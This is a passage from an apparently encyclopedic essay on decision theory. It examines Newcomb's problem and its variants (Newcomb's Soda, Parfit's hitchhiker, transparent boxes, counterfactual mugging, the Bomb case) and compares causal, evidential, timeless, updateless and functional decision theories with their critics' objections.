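To challenge this reply, he devised a counterpart to Newcomb's problem in which evidential decision theory has the same trouble. In Newcomb's Soda, a clinical trial assigns each participant one of two sodas at random, with equal chances. One creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the other for vanilla. Everyone who drinks the chocolate soda gets $1,000,000 after the study, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream gets $1,000. Participants don't know which soda they drank, but 90% of those who choose chocolate ice cream had drunk the chocolate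 soda, and likewise for vanilla.

An evidential agent that reaches the ice cream undecided values the two flavors as follows:

- Chocolate: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000
- Vanilla: 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000

It eats chocolate. If it could commit itself before drinking the soda, however, its commitment would be no evidence about which soda it will get. Committing to chocolate would then be worth $500,000 and committing to vanilla $501,000, so it would commit to vanilla.

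An evidential theorist could say that this isn't inconsistent, because the two decisions provide different evidence. Yudkowsky expected causal theorists to find that excuse weak, since a participant who eats vanilla gets the same amount whether she committed to it or picked it at the last second. He argued that anyone who rejects the evidential theorist's appeal to evidence should also reject the causal theorist's appeal to causes. A causal theorist can resist this parallel. She objects to eating chocolate because it costs $1,000 and does not affect the soda, and this objection doesn't depend on consistency over time.

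Yudkowsky also tried both problems, with 90% accuracy in each, on four friends who had not heard of Newcomb's problem. Three took one box, and all four ended up choosing vanilla, one after first answering chocolate. Four friends are a small sample, but their answers are some evidence against Nozick's suggestion that people might weigh evidential and causal value together, and take one box because the evidential stakes are so much larger. The soda problem has the same stakes, $799,000 evidential and $1,000 causal, so a fixed weighting that favors one box should also favor chocolate. In both problems, the three one-boxers chose the option they would have wanted to commit to in advance.

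### Reflective consistency and fair problems

Yudkowsky then moved from single choices to whole decision rules. A rule has reflective consistency if an agent that uses it does not wish to replace it with another. Every dynamically inconsistent agent fails this test, since it would like its later self to decide differently. A causal agent expecting Newcomb's problem also fails, whatever one thinks about dynamic consistency, because it would prefer a rule identical to its own except for taking one box in that problem. The exception is an agent that values causal reasoning for its own sake at more than a million dollars, and Yudkowsky regarded its consistency as trivial.

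He accepted that wishing for a different rule does not always show a fault in the old one, and gave the Alphabetical Box as an example. A superintelligence offers a parent $1,000 in box A or $2,000 in box B, and will kill her daughter unless she chooses by alphabetical order. It monitors her thoughts, so taking box A to save the child doesn't count. A parent who could edit her own mind would add a clause making her alphabetize in this one situation, but this hardly shows that alphabetizing is the rational way to choose.

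Yudkowsky had to explain why Newcomb's problem is a fair test and the Alphabetical Box is not. He could not simply say that a decision rule is bad if its users do worse and know beforehand that they will. People with the harmful gene who chew gum do worse than people without it who abstain, but this doesn't mean they reasoned badly.

He proposed that a problem is fair if it is "decision-determined", which means that the process that produces the payoff may take account of what the agent decides, and of nothing else about the agent. The Alphabetical Box fails this condition, because two agents can both pick box A and get different results. Newcomb's problem meets it, because anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, for whatever reason. (Nozick's original version narrowly fails. In a footnote, he had the predictor leave box B empty if it foresaw that the agent would toss a coin.)

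The condition applies to the process, and a record of past results can't establish that it holds. Suppose vaccine A makes people ill for a week, and everyone who has taken vaccine B was ill for a month. If they all happened to have a gene that makes them react badly to B, and B would make everyone else ill for only a day, then people without the gene should take B despite the record.

A causal theorist may want a stricter condition, under which payoffs depend only on acts the agent has already performed. Yudkowsky agreed that no agent can do better than a causal one on such problems. He invented an agent named Gloria who does equally well on the wider class of decision-determined problems by working out what happens to agents who make each decision, then making the decision with the best result. By construction, no other agent can systematically outperform her on these problems, and she never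 needs to bind herself. At this stage Yudkowsky claimed only that rational agents who expect to meet predictors would wish to be like Gloria, not that she is rational.

One objection to judging a decision rule by problems in which the decision matters before anyone acts on it is that decisions are meant to bring about good effects through action. On this view, a predictor that rewards a future choice is like an eccentric who pays people to believe that the sky is green. Yudkowsky answered that prediction is not eccentric. In a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a selfish driver will rescue a stranded hitchhiker only if he expects her to pay him afterward, so he has an ordinary financial reason to care what she will do.

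Yudkowsky thought that even a faint link of this kind makes the causal calculation wrong. Suppose a predictor does better than chance by only 0.0001. This would not change the best choice in Newcomb's problem, where one-boxing has the higher expected value only if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. But when an agent has to choose an amount, such as how much to invest, even a small error in expected value can change the best amount.

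### What a causal agent would turn itself into

Yudkowsky imagined Reena, a resolute causal agent who worries that she may face an unforeseen problem with a predictor. She resolves to do whatever Gloria would do in any such problem. In doing so, he wrote, she "transforms herself wholly into Gloria".

This is too strong. Suppose a causal agent can rewrite its own decision rule on Tuesday and will face Newcomb's problem twice. One predictor examined it on Monday and has already filled box B or left it empty. Another will examine it on Wednesday. On Tuesday, the agent reasons that if it rewrites itself as a one-boxer, the second predictor will fill the box, and it will gain $999,000. But the rewrite can't affect what the first predictor did, so taking only one box in that game would cost the agent $1,000.

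It therefore writes a rule that takes one box when the prediction depends causally on the rewrite and takes both boxes otherwise. If both predictors are accurate, the new agent gets $1,000,000 from the second game and $1,000 from the first. Gloria would get $1,000,000 from each. The new agent will also take both boxes if a third predictor makes its forecast on Thursday, after the rewrite, using only a copy of the agent taken on Monday, because the rewrite has no causal effect on that forecast.

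This successor is usually called "Son of CDT" (CDT stands for causal decision theory), which is also the title of its entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia. As Yudkowsky and Soares describe in their 2017 paper, a causal agent changes its rule for future problems but keeps the old one for problems already under way. They consider it a flaw in a theory if following it means abandoning it as soon as possible. They also report that some causal theorists, including Joyce, accept this result and hold that it can be rational to decide differently at different times.

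The successor limits how far the argument can go on premises that a causal theorist accepts. She can agree that rewriting herself on Tuesday was a good idea, and that doing so on Sunday would have been even better. Neither gives her a reason to take one box from the predictor that examined her on Monday. To reach timeless decision theory, she would also have to accept that her choice matters to a prediction it did not cause, which she denied from the start.

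### From binding oneself to acting

Yudkowsky and Soares write that if it is rational to precommit to something, it should also be rational to "*behave as though* one has precommitted", provided one does so predictably.

This principle is false in general, as the Alphabetical Box shows. It is rational for the parent to make herself alphabetize, but without the superintelligence's threat she would have no reason to do it. The principle is more plausible for decision-determined problems, where agents who act the same way get the same outcomes. In those problems, binding oneself has no advantage over predictably choosing the same act. But as the causal theorist will point out, the agent at the boxes isn't choosing whether to be predictable, because the predictor has already made its prediction.

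Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, further distinguishes binding oneself to take one box from deciding to take one. An agent that binds itself turns its future self into an automaton, which takes one box without deciding to. Schwarz grants that an ideally rational agent would be able to bind itself and would do so if warned in time, but he denies that such an agent could rationally *decide* on one box. If he is right, we can use the value of binding oneself to choose which machine to build in advance, but not to work out how to reason if we haven't built it.

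Joyce makes a similar point through a conversation between two women, which Yudkowsky quotes. Rachel takes the extra $1,000, and Irene refuses it and is rich. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were more like her. Rachel says she does, but only in the sense that she wishes she had Irene's options, with a million dollars waiting for her. She says this doesn't mean she approves of Irene's choice. Yudkowsky found the answer unsatisfying because Irene got those options only by being someone who refuses the money, not through a gene or a rich uncle.

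Gibbard and Harper gave the best-known reply to the question of why causal theorists aren't rich if they are so rational. They wrote that if someone predicts behavior well and pays people for predicted irrationality, then "irrationality will be richly rewarded". Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor pays for one-boxing, however the agent arrived at it. Whether one-boxing is irrational is the question under dispute, so a causal theorist can't cite its irrationality as an independent reason to dismiss one-boxers' larger winnings.

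Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, reads Gibbard and Harper more charitably. He takes them to mean that the predictor rewards an act that happens to be irrational, and he thinks causal theorists should accept without qualification that rational agents end up worse off in this problem. This position is consistent, but it gives anyone who isn't already a causal theorist little reason to adopt it.

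### Blaming the lack of a binding device

Causal theorists can also explain bad results by blaming the agent's inability to bind itself. The philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne illustrated this in 2004 with a story about Satan's apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes in two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, and each piece is worth its share of that. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, a loss of 10 for her.

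Eve's decision about any one piece doesn't affect her decisions about the others. Taking one more piece can't turn a finite number taken into an infinite number, so she is always better off taking it. She takes them all and ends up at 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself at the start to stop after a hundred pieces, she would get nearly all of the apple and remain in Eden. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne concluded that her rule is sound and that she is unlucky to be unable to bind herself.

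Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, calls the idea behind this defense the Binding Principle. Under this principle, a theory's unwelcome results don't count against it if they arise only for agents that can't bind themselves. He rejects it because a problem with a binding option is a different problem. Telling Eve that she would have been fine with an extra option doesn't excuse the advice she got without it.

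He compares the principle with an older defense of causal decision theory. In one puzzle, a man must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death, who predicts people well, is probably waiting wherever he will go. As soon as the man settles on one city, causal reasoning favors the other. Some philosophers replied that he could choose by a random device. Meacham notes that this helps only if Death can't predict the device, in which case the man's chance of survival rises to one half and he is much better off than in the original puzzle.

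Meacham grants that a theory shouldn't lose marks for a bad result that no rule could avoid without a binding device. But some rules do avoid these results. He describes one that he calls committal decision theory, in which an agent evaluates complete strategies from the standpoint of its initial beliefs and values. A strategy assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face, and its value is

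sum over possible worlds w of: initial probability of w, supposing the strategy × initial value of w.

The agent then performs whatever act the best strategy assigns to its present situation. It needs no willpower, foresight or actual promise to itself. Had Eve followed this rule, she would have stopped after some finite number of pieces. (No number is quite the best, since one more piece would always be slightly better, so Meacham lets her settle for a good one.)

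This rule has its own problems. Meacham gives the example of an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but believes that she will drink if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so under this rule she should go to the bar. Anyone who defends acting as one would have committed to act needs to explain how the rule applies when a person is likely to break the commitment.

The Binding Principle would not fix causal decision theory's failure in Newcomb's problem. Meacham points out that the predictor might have made its forecast before the agent was born. In that case, an agent that follows causal decision theory would still take both boxes and get $1,000, even if it could bind itself perfectly, because no commitment it could make would affect the forecast.

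### Whether one-boxers do better

If neither side can rely on its own idea of rationality without begging the question, an obvious alternative is to compare results. Yudkowsky and Soares openly say that their argument from precommitment gets its force from how much agents earn. Schwarz rejects this standard and holds that two-boxing is rational despite its poor results.

Greene systematically defends judging by results. He compares a decision theorist to a scientist testing a drug, who varies one thing and controls for everything else. In Newcomb's problem, if the experimenter varies the act and keeps the prediction fixed, two-boxers do better by $1,000. If she varies the agent's decision theory, and the predictor responds accurately to each kind of agent, those whose theory recommends one-boxing do better by about $1 million. Both experiments measure causal effects. On Greene's account,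 the dispute is about whether rationality belongs to acts or to ways of choosing them.

He restricts the test much as Yudkowsky does. We learn nothing about causal decision theory from a demon that kills everyone who uses it, just as a flu drug doesn't fail if someone poisons all the patients who take it. He also explains why McClennen's resolute chooser does not win often enough. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the agent hears about the prediction only after it has been made, so the resolute chooser has made no resolution and takes both boxes.

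Meacham's rule does not need an actual resolution, but Greene finds a problem with its causal version. An agent that sets aside all its evidence doesn't know whether the prediction has happened yet. If it assigns probability q to the prediction being in the future, and the predictor is nearly perfect, a one-boxing strategy gains about $1,000,000 × q and costs about $1,000, so it is worthwhile only if q is above roughly 0.001. It is hard to see what q should be for an agent with no evidence about anything, or why the number of boxes to take should depend on it. Greene suggests that functional decision theory might avoid this problem, since it does not depend on the order of events.

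But Greene's own test only partly supports that theory. If the prediction came before the agent's birth, the agent's decision theory can't have influenced it, and Greene says that an experiment on such a case would test whatever produced the agent. Timeless and functional decision theorists also take one box in this case, so they need a reason beyond the causal effects of adopting a theory.

Schwarz doubts that one-boxers do better overall, even if results are the right measure. He imagines a case called Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same as before, but a demon has worked out what the agent would do in the original Newcomb's problem. It put a million dollars in the opaque box only if the agent would have taken both boxes there. Everyone takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, since there is no reason not to. People who would one-box in the original problem leave with $1,000, and people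 who would two-box leave with $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no reason to think this case is more far-fetched or less fair than Newcomb's.

Yudkowsky's fairness condition excludes Newcomb's Revenge, because it allows the payoff to depend only on decisions that the agent definitely faces at some point in the problem, and someone in Newcomb's Revenge may never face the original boxes. But the same clause, read strictly, would also exclude Parfit's hitchhiker, who never has to decide whether to pay the driver if he leaves her in the desert. Yudkowsky used that case to show that prediction matters in ordinary life, so he can't dismiss Schwarz's demon on this ground without losing his best example.

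A better reply is available if the agent knows that it will face both problems and both predictors are perfect. One-boxing in the original problem earns $1,000,000 there and $1,000 in the revenge game, for a total of $1,001,000. Two-boxing earns $1,000 and then $1,001,000, for a total of $1,002,000. A timeless agent counts everything that depends on its decision, so it takes both boxes in the original problem and gets the larger sum, which means the demon can beat it only if it doesn't know about the demon.

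Schwarz's remaining question is which kind of predictor an agent is more likely to meet. One reader told him that people constantly judge one another's character to decide how far to trust each other, whereas demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. This seems right, but it helps the timeless theorist less than one might expect because, as Schwarz replied, real people also care about integrity and their reputations, so they may have ordinary reasons to be trustworthy. Yudkowsky had observed that even a causal agent will leave the $1,000 behind if doing so makes a future predictor sufficiently more likely to fill the box. The theories differ only when someone predicts the agent by means other than its past behavior and the agent would otherwise prefer to cheat.

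### Reading the theory as a commitment

Some critics think the whole debate rests on a confusion. They say a decision theory tells us which decisions are sensible, not which dispositions are useful to have. The 2026 forum post *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* quotes this objection and calls it a way to "define your way to victory".

Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, suggests conceding the word "rational" to the critics and keeping everything else. (LessWrong is the online forum where much of the work on timeless decision theory and its successors appeared.) He asks readers to commit now to always doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who had made this "great commitment" would take one box and could agree with causal theorists that the act is irrational. Decision theory would still study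 which choices are rational, and a separate subject, commitment theory, would study how we should force our future selves to be irrational.

Schmied argues that this proposal gives the same practical advice as functional decision theory without the claims that many people find absurd. The hardest of these to accept comes from the Bomb case, in which functional decision theory recommends taking a box that the agent can see contains a live bomb. Schmied considers Meacham's theory the academic theory closest to functional decision theory, but thinks Meacham made it harder to accept by calling such acts rational. Schmied presents the proposal mainly as a way to persuade people. In a footnote, he says that he prefers a different view and that the proposal ultimately fails because nobody can avoid the metaphysical questions.

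He also calls the great commitment "tautologically good", since it can only be good to commit to what it would be good to have committed to. But which commitments are good depends on when the agent judges them. A causal agent choosing today would value only commitments that can influence predictions not yet made. Its great commitment would therefore produce the limited successor described above, which still takes both boxes if the predictor made its prediction before the commitment.

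Schmied answers that the difference should never leave anyone worse off in practice, because nobody has been studying people closely enough to distinguish those who would later make the great commitment from those who would later adopt functional decision theory. He is probably right about people. But the two theories then agree only when there are no good early predictors, and the disputed cases include such predictors.

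Wei Dai, whose earlier work on decision theory Schmied cites, objected to giving up the word "rational". He thought that what counts as rational is a central part of what we ought to do, and that settling it matters more than making particular recommendations easier to accept. He did not want to concede that we should make our future selves irrational before ruling out a simpler account in which we always do what is rational. Schmied replied that rationality might have two sides, one for decisions and one for commitments. Dai answered that a compromise adopted to persuade people could win followers quickly but leave everyone more confused about the concept later.

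Another reader asked whether he had just committed himself to "always saying $9 in a $10 ultimatum game", in which one player proposes how to split the money and the other can only accept or refuse. The joke has a point, because Schmied leaves the contents of the great commitment for later research, so a person who makes it doesn't yet know what he has agreed to do.

Schwarz's distinction between being bound and deciding also applies to this proposal. Schmied describes the commitment as a psychological change, a sense of loyalty to one's past self that may be strong enough to withstand fear. If the agent can't break the commitment, it no longer has a decision to make. If it still can, then when it chooses, it can ask what it gains by keeping to a plan whose benefits, if any, it has already received.

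## Keeping a commitment after seeing that it will cost you

In the original Newcomb's problem, an agent doesn't know what is in box B, so it can leave the $1,000 behind in the hope that the box is full. In harder cases, the agent has already seen how things turned out, and keeping to its plan can only make it worse off. According to functional decision theory, it should keep to the plan anyway. Some philosophers think this advice is absurd, and it is unclear how much of it follows from the theory Yudkowsky set out in 2010.

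### Paying the driver

Yudkowsky and Soares give a numerical version of Parfit's hitchhiker. An agent is dying in the desert, and death would cost her the equivalent of $1,000,000. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy.

Suppose the agent is someone who would pay. The driver believes her 99% of the time and wrongly leaves her behind 1% of the time, so her expected loss is

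0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990.

If she would refuse, the driver sees through her promise 99% of the time. Her expected loss is then

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.

Paying is the better plan by $979,010, and it would still be better with any driver who is right more than about 50.03% of the time.

Once the agent is in the city, though, the driver can't take her back to the desert. A causal decision theorist sees that paying would cost $1,000 and bring about nothing she wants. An evidential decision theorist agrees, even though she takes one box in Newcomb's problem. She already knows that she has survived, so paying would only be news that she is $1,000 poorer. If these agents can foresee how they will reason in the city, they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them to die. (Yudkowsky and Soares cite Hintze (2014) for this point.)

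A functional decision theorist asks what would have happened if her decision function yielded "refuse" when given the information that she is in the city. The driver would probably have foreseen the refusal and driven off without her, so she pays.

### Two full boxes

The philosopher Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor put the million in box B only if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. An agent who sees two full boxes knows it can take both for $1,001,000 or only box B for $1,000,000. Causal and evidential decision theorists would take both. An accurate predictor foresees this, so they usually find box B empty.

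Yudkowsky and Soares call leaving the $1,000 here "precisely equivalent" to paying the driver.

| | Parfit's hitchhiker | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|
| What the other party forecasts | Whether the agent will pay once in the city | Whether the agent will leave $1,000 on seeing two full boxes |
| What a favorable forecast brings | A rescue worth $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 in box B |
| What the agent knows when choosing | She is safe | Box B is full |
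| What keeping to the plan costs | $1,000 | $1,000 |

One small difference is that an agent who finds box B empty can still take the $1,000, whereas a hitchhiker in the desert has nothing to choose. Suppose the agent would take the $1,000 in that case, which is clearly right. With a predictor who is 99% accurate, the two policies for full boxes are worth:

- Leave the $1,000: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
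- Take both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

A functional decision theorist makes this calculation while looking at the million dollars. When she imagines taking both boxes, she mostly imagines seeing an empty box instead of the money.

Many people would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect this is because the first story draws attention to death and the second to money. They add that cheating someone who saved your life is also a moral matter. They conclude that we should put little trust in intuitions that are this sensitive to framing.

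In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz suggests a way to explain the difference without dismissing the intuitions. He writes that if he were designing an agent for a world like ours, he would build a causal decision theorist who cares what happens to other people. This agent would still take both transparent boxes. Someone who pays the driver and takes both boxes may similarly care about keeping her word to a person who helped her. Yudkowsky and Soares strictly rule out this explanation by using dollars to stand for everything the agent values, but readers may not manage to set their own values aside.

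An evidential decision theorist would pay to wear a blindfold to avoid seeing into the transparent boxes. This conflicts with economists' usual assumption that a rational agent never expects to be worse off for learning something. With the blindfold, she faces the ordinary Newcomb's problem, takes one box and expects $990,000. Without it, she expects $11,000. She should therefore pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold, assuming that the predictor takes it into account. A functional decision theorist would not pay for it, because she would leave the $1,000 either way.

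### Paying after the coin has landed

The hitchhiker who pays is alive, and the agent who leaves the $1,000 has a million, but the agent who pays in counterfactual mugging gets nothing in return, now or later. In this problem, which Vladimir Nesov described in 2009, an honest and reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he gives the agent $10,000, provided he predicts that the agent would have paid him $100 on tails. If it lands tails, he asks for the $100. The coin has landed tails, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

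Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. Being willing to pay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a favorable forecast by more than one percentage point, since that is when the expected gain on heads exceeds the expected cost on tails. So an agent who could bind itself before the toss would bind itself to pay.

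The hitchhiker can reason that if she were the kind of person who refuses, she would not be in the city. Nothing similar is true here, because the coin would have landed tails whatever the agent was disposed to do. The agent could have received the $10,000 only if the coin had landed heads.

A card game in *Embedded Agency* (2019) has the same structure without an explicit predictor. Alice receives a card that is either High or Low, and she may show it. She wants the other player to think it is Low. Suppose she loses p² dollars, where p is the probability the other player then assigns to High. Once she sees that her card is Low, she can reduce her loss to zero by showing it. But if she always shows Low cards, hiding a card reveals that it is High, so she loses $0 half the time and $1 half the time, an average of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, p stays at one half and she loses 25 cents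 every time.

The better policy therefore requires Alice to hide a Low card even when showing it would save her 25 cents. This seems much less strange than paying a mugger over a coin toss, and people who are good at keeping secrets do something similar. But Alice gains from hiding Low cards only if the other player understands how she plays.

### Choosing without updating

The choice in all these cases depends on how the agent uses its observations. Ordinarily, an agent that sees tails raises its probability for tails to 1 and then compares its options, so paying is a certain loss of $100. In updateless choice, as in Meacham's committal decision theory, the agent instead follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything. It keeps the probability of heads at one half when comparing policies, so the $10,000 still counts in favor of paying.

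Wei Dai proposed a theory of this kind in 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He imagined the agent as a program, S, whose input is all its memories and sensory data. The world is a larger program that runs S at various points, and the agent may be unsure which of several candidate programs is the real one. For each output S could give on its present input, S computes how every candidate world would run. It then gives the output with the highest expected value, using the probabilities it started with. It keeps every world in the calculation, even those its observations rule out.

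In counterfactual mugging, S receives the input "tails" only if the coin lands tails, but if it lands heads, the predictor must still predict what S would return on that input. S's output on "tails" therefore affects the outcome whichever way the coin lands, so S pays. Dai assumed that S has some "mathematical intuition" for judging how its output affects the predictor's forecast. This leaves open the same problem with logical counterfactuals that Yudkowsky's theory has.

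An updateless agent still learns from evidence. Dai illustrated this with an urn containing five red and five white balls. Someone draws the balls one at a time, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball is red and is scored on accuracy. After one red ball, four of the remaining nine are red, so the agent's best answer is 4/9, just as if it had updated, because the answer it chooses for the case where the first ball is red affects its score only in that case. An updateless agent chooses differently from an updating one when its response to one observation affects what happens to it in situations where it would have observed something else.

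Functional decision theory reaches the same results by changing which output the agent considers. The causal formula includes the condition OBS = x, which restricts the calculation to cases that fit the observation. The functional formula drops this condition and makes x an input to the function. An agent that sees tails considers its function's output for "tails" without changing the probabilities it assigns to the coin, so it pays the $100.

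*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes functional decision theory as updateless choice combined with an alternative notion of causality. To act as it would ideally have precommitted to act, an agent must choose a decision rule instead of a single decision and stop conditioning on what it has observed. The second change makes no difference in Newcomb's original problem or in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact twin, because the agent learns nothing relevant before it chooses.

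### How far the 2010 theory goes

In the abstract of his 2010 paper, Yudkowsky claims three results for timeless decision theory: one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, the same answer as causal decision theory in cases like the chewing-gum gene problem, and cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. None of these requires the agent to ignore something it has seen. For the harder cases that do, his forum posts are the best evidence of what he intended.

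In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he listed Parfit's hitchhiker among the problems that the theory solves. He explained how in another post from 2009, *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*. When the agent calculates probabilities, it takes the rest of the universe as given, except for facts that depend on its own output. It recalculates those for each output it considers, even if it already knows them. Whether the agent is in the city depends on its output, so when it supposes that it refuses to pay, it calculates that it would have been left in the desert. It therefore pays. By the same reasoning, it should leave the $1,000 in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem.

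The coin in counterfactual mugging does not depend on the agent's output. An agent that follows timeless decision theory's instructions therefore takes tails as given whichever option it considers, sees only a loss of $100 and refuses to pay. Yudkowsky seems to have recognized this, because he noted that the theory left some problems open and that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of them with their updateless theory.

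On this account, timeless decision theory is updateless only about observations that its own choice influences. Yudkowsky later departed from this account, saying that Dai's theory handles the hitchhiker and the transparent boxes but timeless decision theory does not. His reason was that a dishonest hitchhiker dies because of what she would have done in a situation she never reaches. This contradicts his 2009 posts, and the 2010 paper can't settle the matter because it never states the rule as a formal algorithm.

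People have also disagreed about whether TDT pays in counterfactual mugging. A reply to the forum question *Does TDT pay in Counterfactual Mugging?* calls the theory underspecified and reports that Nesov thought one could set it up by hand to pay, while others doubted this. One way would be to include the heads case in the agent's model as something it still cares about after seeing tails. But then whoever builds the model has already decided that the agent should pay, and the theory has contributed very little.

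Updateless choice handles all these cases alike, but it has its own drawbacks. Yudkowsky found the Nesov–Dai theory "even stranger" than his own. As he understood it, an agent would give weight to instances of itself in universes it knows are impossible, such as one where the third decimal digit of pi is 3. A mugger could then use a digit of pi instead of a coin. *Embedded Agency* also points out that updateless choice makes sense only if the agent's earlier self could foresee every situation that might arise.

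Even the figure of $4,950 depends on what the agent expected beforehand. Suppose a second predictor takes $10,000 on heads from anyone who would pay the first predictor on tails. If the agent initially thought it equally likely to meet either one, the possible gain and the possible fine cancel out, and being willing to pay only loses money. An updating agent that meets the first predictor can ignore the second, but an updateless agent must still account for the second, so it needs reasonable probabilities for every predictor it might have met.

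Dai later became less confident. In the discussion of *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he recalled that his theory had looked like a clear advance because it seemed to solve several problems at once. Nobody knew then that its open problems would stay open for so long.

### A bomb in plain view

The philosopher Will MacAskill devised the Bomb case for *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left box is free, but the agent can see that it contains a live bomb, which will burn her to death if she takes it. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there because she forecast that the agent would take the right box. If she had forecast that the agent would take the left box, she would have put no bomb there. The predictor's error rate is one in a trillion trillion. The agent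 is the last person in the universe and will never meet another predictor, so nobody else can learn anything from her choice.

If her policy on seeing a bomb is to go right, she almost certainly sees one and pays $100. If her policy is to go left, she loses nothing unless the predictor makes a mistake, in which case she dies. Going left is the better policy in advance whenever

10⁻²⁴ × (value of avoiding death) < $100,

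which means whenever she values avoiding death at less than $10²⁶. That is roughly a trillion times the yearly output of the world economy. A functional decision theorist with any ordinary valuation of her life therefore takes the box with the bomb in it.

MacAskill and Schwarz object that a theory of rational choice should not recommend a loss that the agent knows about and that achieves nothing. The agent can see the bomb, and she can save her life for $100. No choice open to her will remove the bomb, even though she would probably not be facing one if she were the kind of person who goes left. Schwarz calls such recommendations "insane", and his examples include the transparent boxes and a blackmailer who asks for only $1. He acknowledges that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

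He also has a more technical complaint, that functional decision theory can evaluate an act solely by what happens in situations where the agent doesn't perform it. In the Bomb case, nearly all the value of "go left on seeing the bomb" comes from situations where there is no bomb. We can use that value to judge whether the policy is a good one to have, but it is less obvious that it measures how good the act is for someone looking at the bomb.

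### What defenders can reply

Defenders can point out that the case almost never happens. If ten billion people who would all go left each faced the boxes once a second, one of them would see a bomb about every three million years. The theory also recommends going left only when its expected cost, averaged over everyone who might face the boxes, is below $100. With a 99% accurate predictor, it would recommend going right to anyone who values her life at more than about $9,900.

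In practice, a person who saw the bomb should also doubt the story. Suppose she began with a one-in-a-billion suspicion that the predictor was a fraud who always plants a bomb. A policy of going left would kill her with a probability of about one in a billion, so it would be better only if she valued her life at less than $100 billion. If her suspicion were one in 100,000, the cutoff would be $10 million. For a real person with such doubts, going right could easily be the better choice under functional decision theory.

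But this does not answer MacAskill, who stipulates that the predictor is as accurate as described and that the bomb is there. Telling someone in that position that she is unlikely to be there doesn't help her decide what to do. A defender who relies on her doubts also concedes that without them, she would burn if she followed the theory.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept the conclusion that an agent should follow the better policy even if she ends up with "low utility in the world corresponding to her actual observations". In their example, an agent refuses a blackmailer even though she knows he predicted wrongly. They add that even a causal decision theorist would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed functional decision theory, because the daughter would get more of what she wants out of life.

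The policy of going left does do better when evaluated in advance, but the reply doesn't explain why an agent should still judge her options from that earlier standpoint when she knows more now. The example of the daughter doesn't give a reason either. Parents might well want their daughter to be disposed to go left, but if they could watch her standing in front of the bomb, they would hope that she went right.

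Schwarz thinks that whether functional decision theorists do better depends on what one compares. Among people who see two full boxes, those who take both leave with $1,000 more. Among people who see the bomb, only those who go right survive. Functional decision theorists do better only if one also counts how their dispositions affect which situations they get into. Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing an agent should count this but, as with binding, he denies that it settles what the agent should do.

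MacAskill's "global" version of causal decision theory keeps both judgments by evaluating acts separately from dispositions, as other causal theorists do in Newcomb's problem. The forum post *coherent care* discusses similar views, on which updateless theories evaluate policies and ordinary theories evaluate acts, and argues against this reconciliation. The reconciliation explains why both sides' intuitions seem compelling. But the agent in front of the bomb can take only one box, and the two judgments still support different boxes. On MacAskill's view, she should in effect follow the judgment about acts, which his opponents dispute.

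*A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* replies that MacAskill's case adds only more extreme outcomes to counterfactual mugging. One could make causal decision theory look equally bad by asking whether its followers would take both boxes for an extra cent when the predictor gives eternal bliss to people it expects to take one. This is a good reason not to rely too heavily on our horror at the bomb. However, the two cases also differ in structure. The agent's disposition doesn't affect how the coin lands, but the bomb is there because of a forecast of what she would do. An agent that followed Yudkowsky's 2009 instructions would refuse to pay the mugger but would go left in the Bomb case. So someone can consistently accept the verdict in one case and reject it in the other.

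Schwarz gives another example, in which functional decision theory's recommendation is harder to defend by appealing to policies. A man is deciding whether to have children, knowing that they would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed the theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man might never have existed, and he would much prefer a miserable life to none. According to Schwarz, the theory therefore recommends that he have children despite the misery.

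A defender could compare him to the hitchhiker, who is also alive only because of the answer the theory gives. But the driver acted on a prediction of the hitchhiker's own choice, while the father never considered what his son would do. Nothing the man could ever have resolved to do would have affected his father's choice. The defender could instead deny that the father and son face the same decision. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, the output depends on the agent's beliefs, values and observations, and a father and son are unlikely to share all of these. Whether this saves the man from a miserable life depends on how similar two people's reasoning must be for one answer to determine what both of them do, which the theory does not yet specify.

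## When a choice also settles what a simulation does

A father and son may reason too differently for one answer to determine what both do. The link is clearer when a predictor simulates the agent. Defenders of timeless decision theory hold that when the agent takes one box, its simulation does too, and that the agent should take this into account when it chooses. Two different arguments lead to this conclusion, and people often confuse them.

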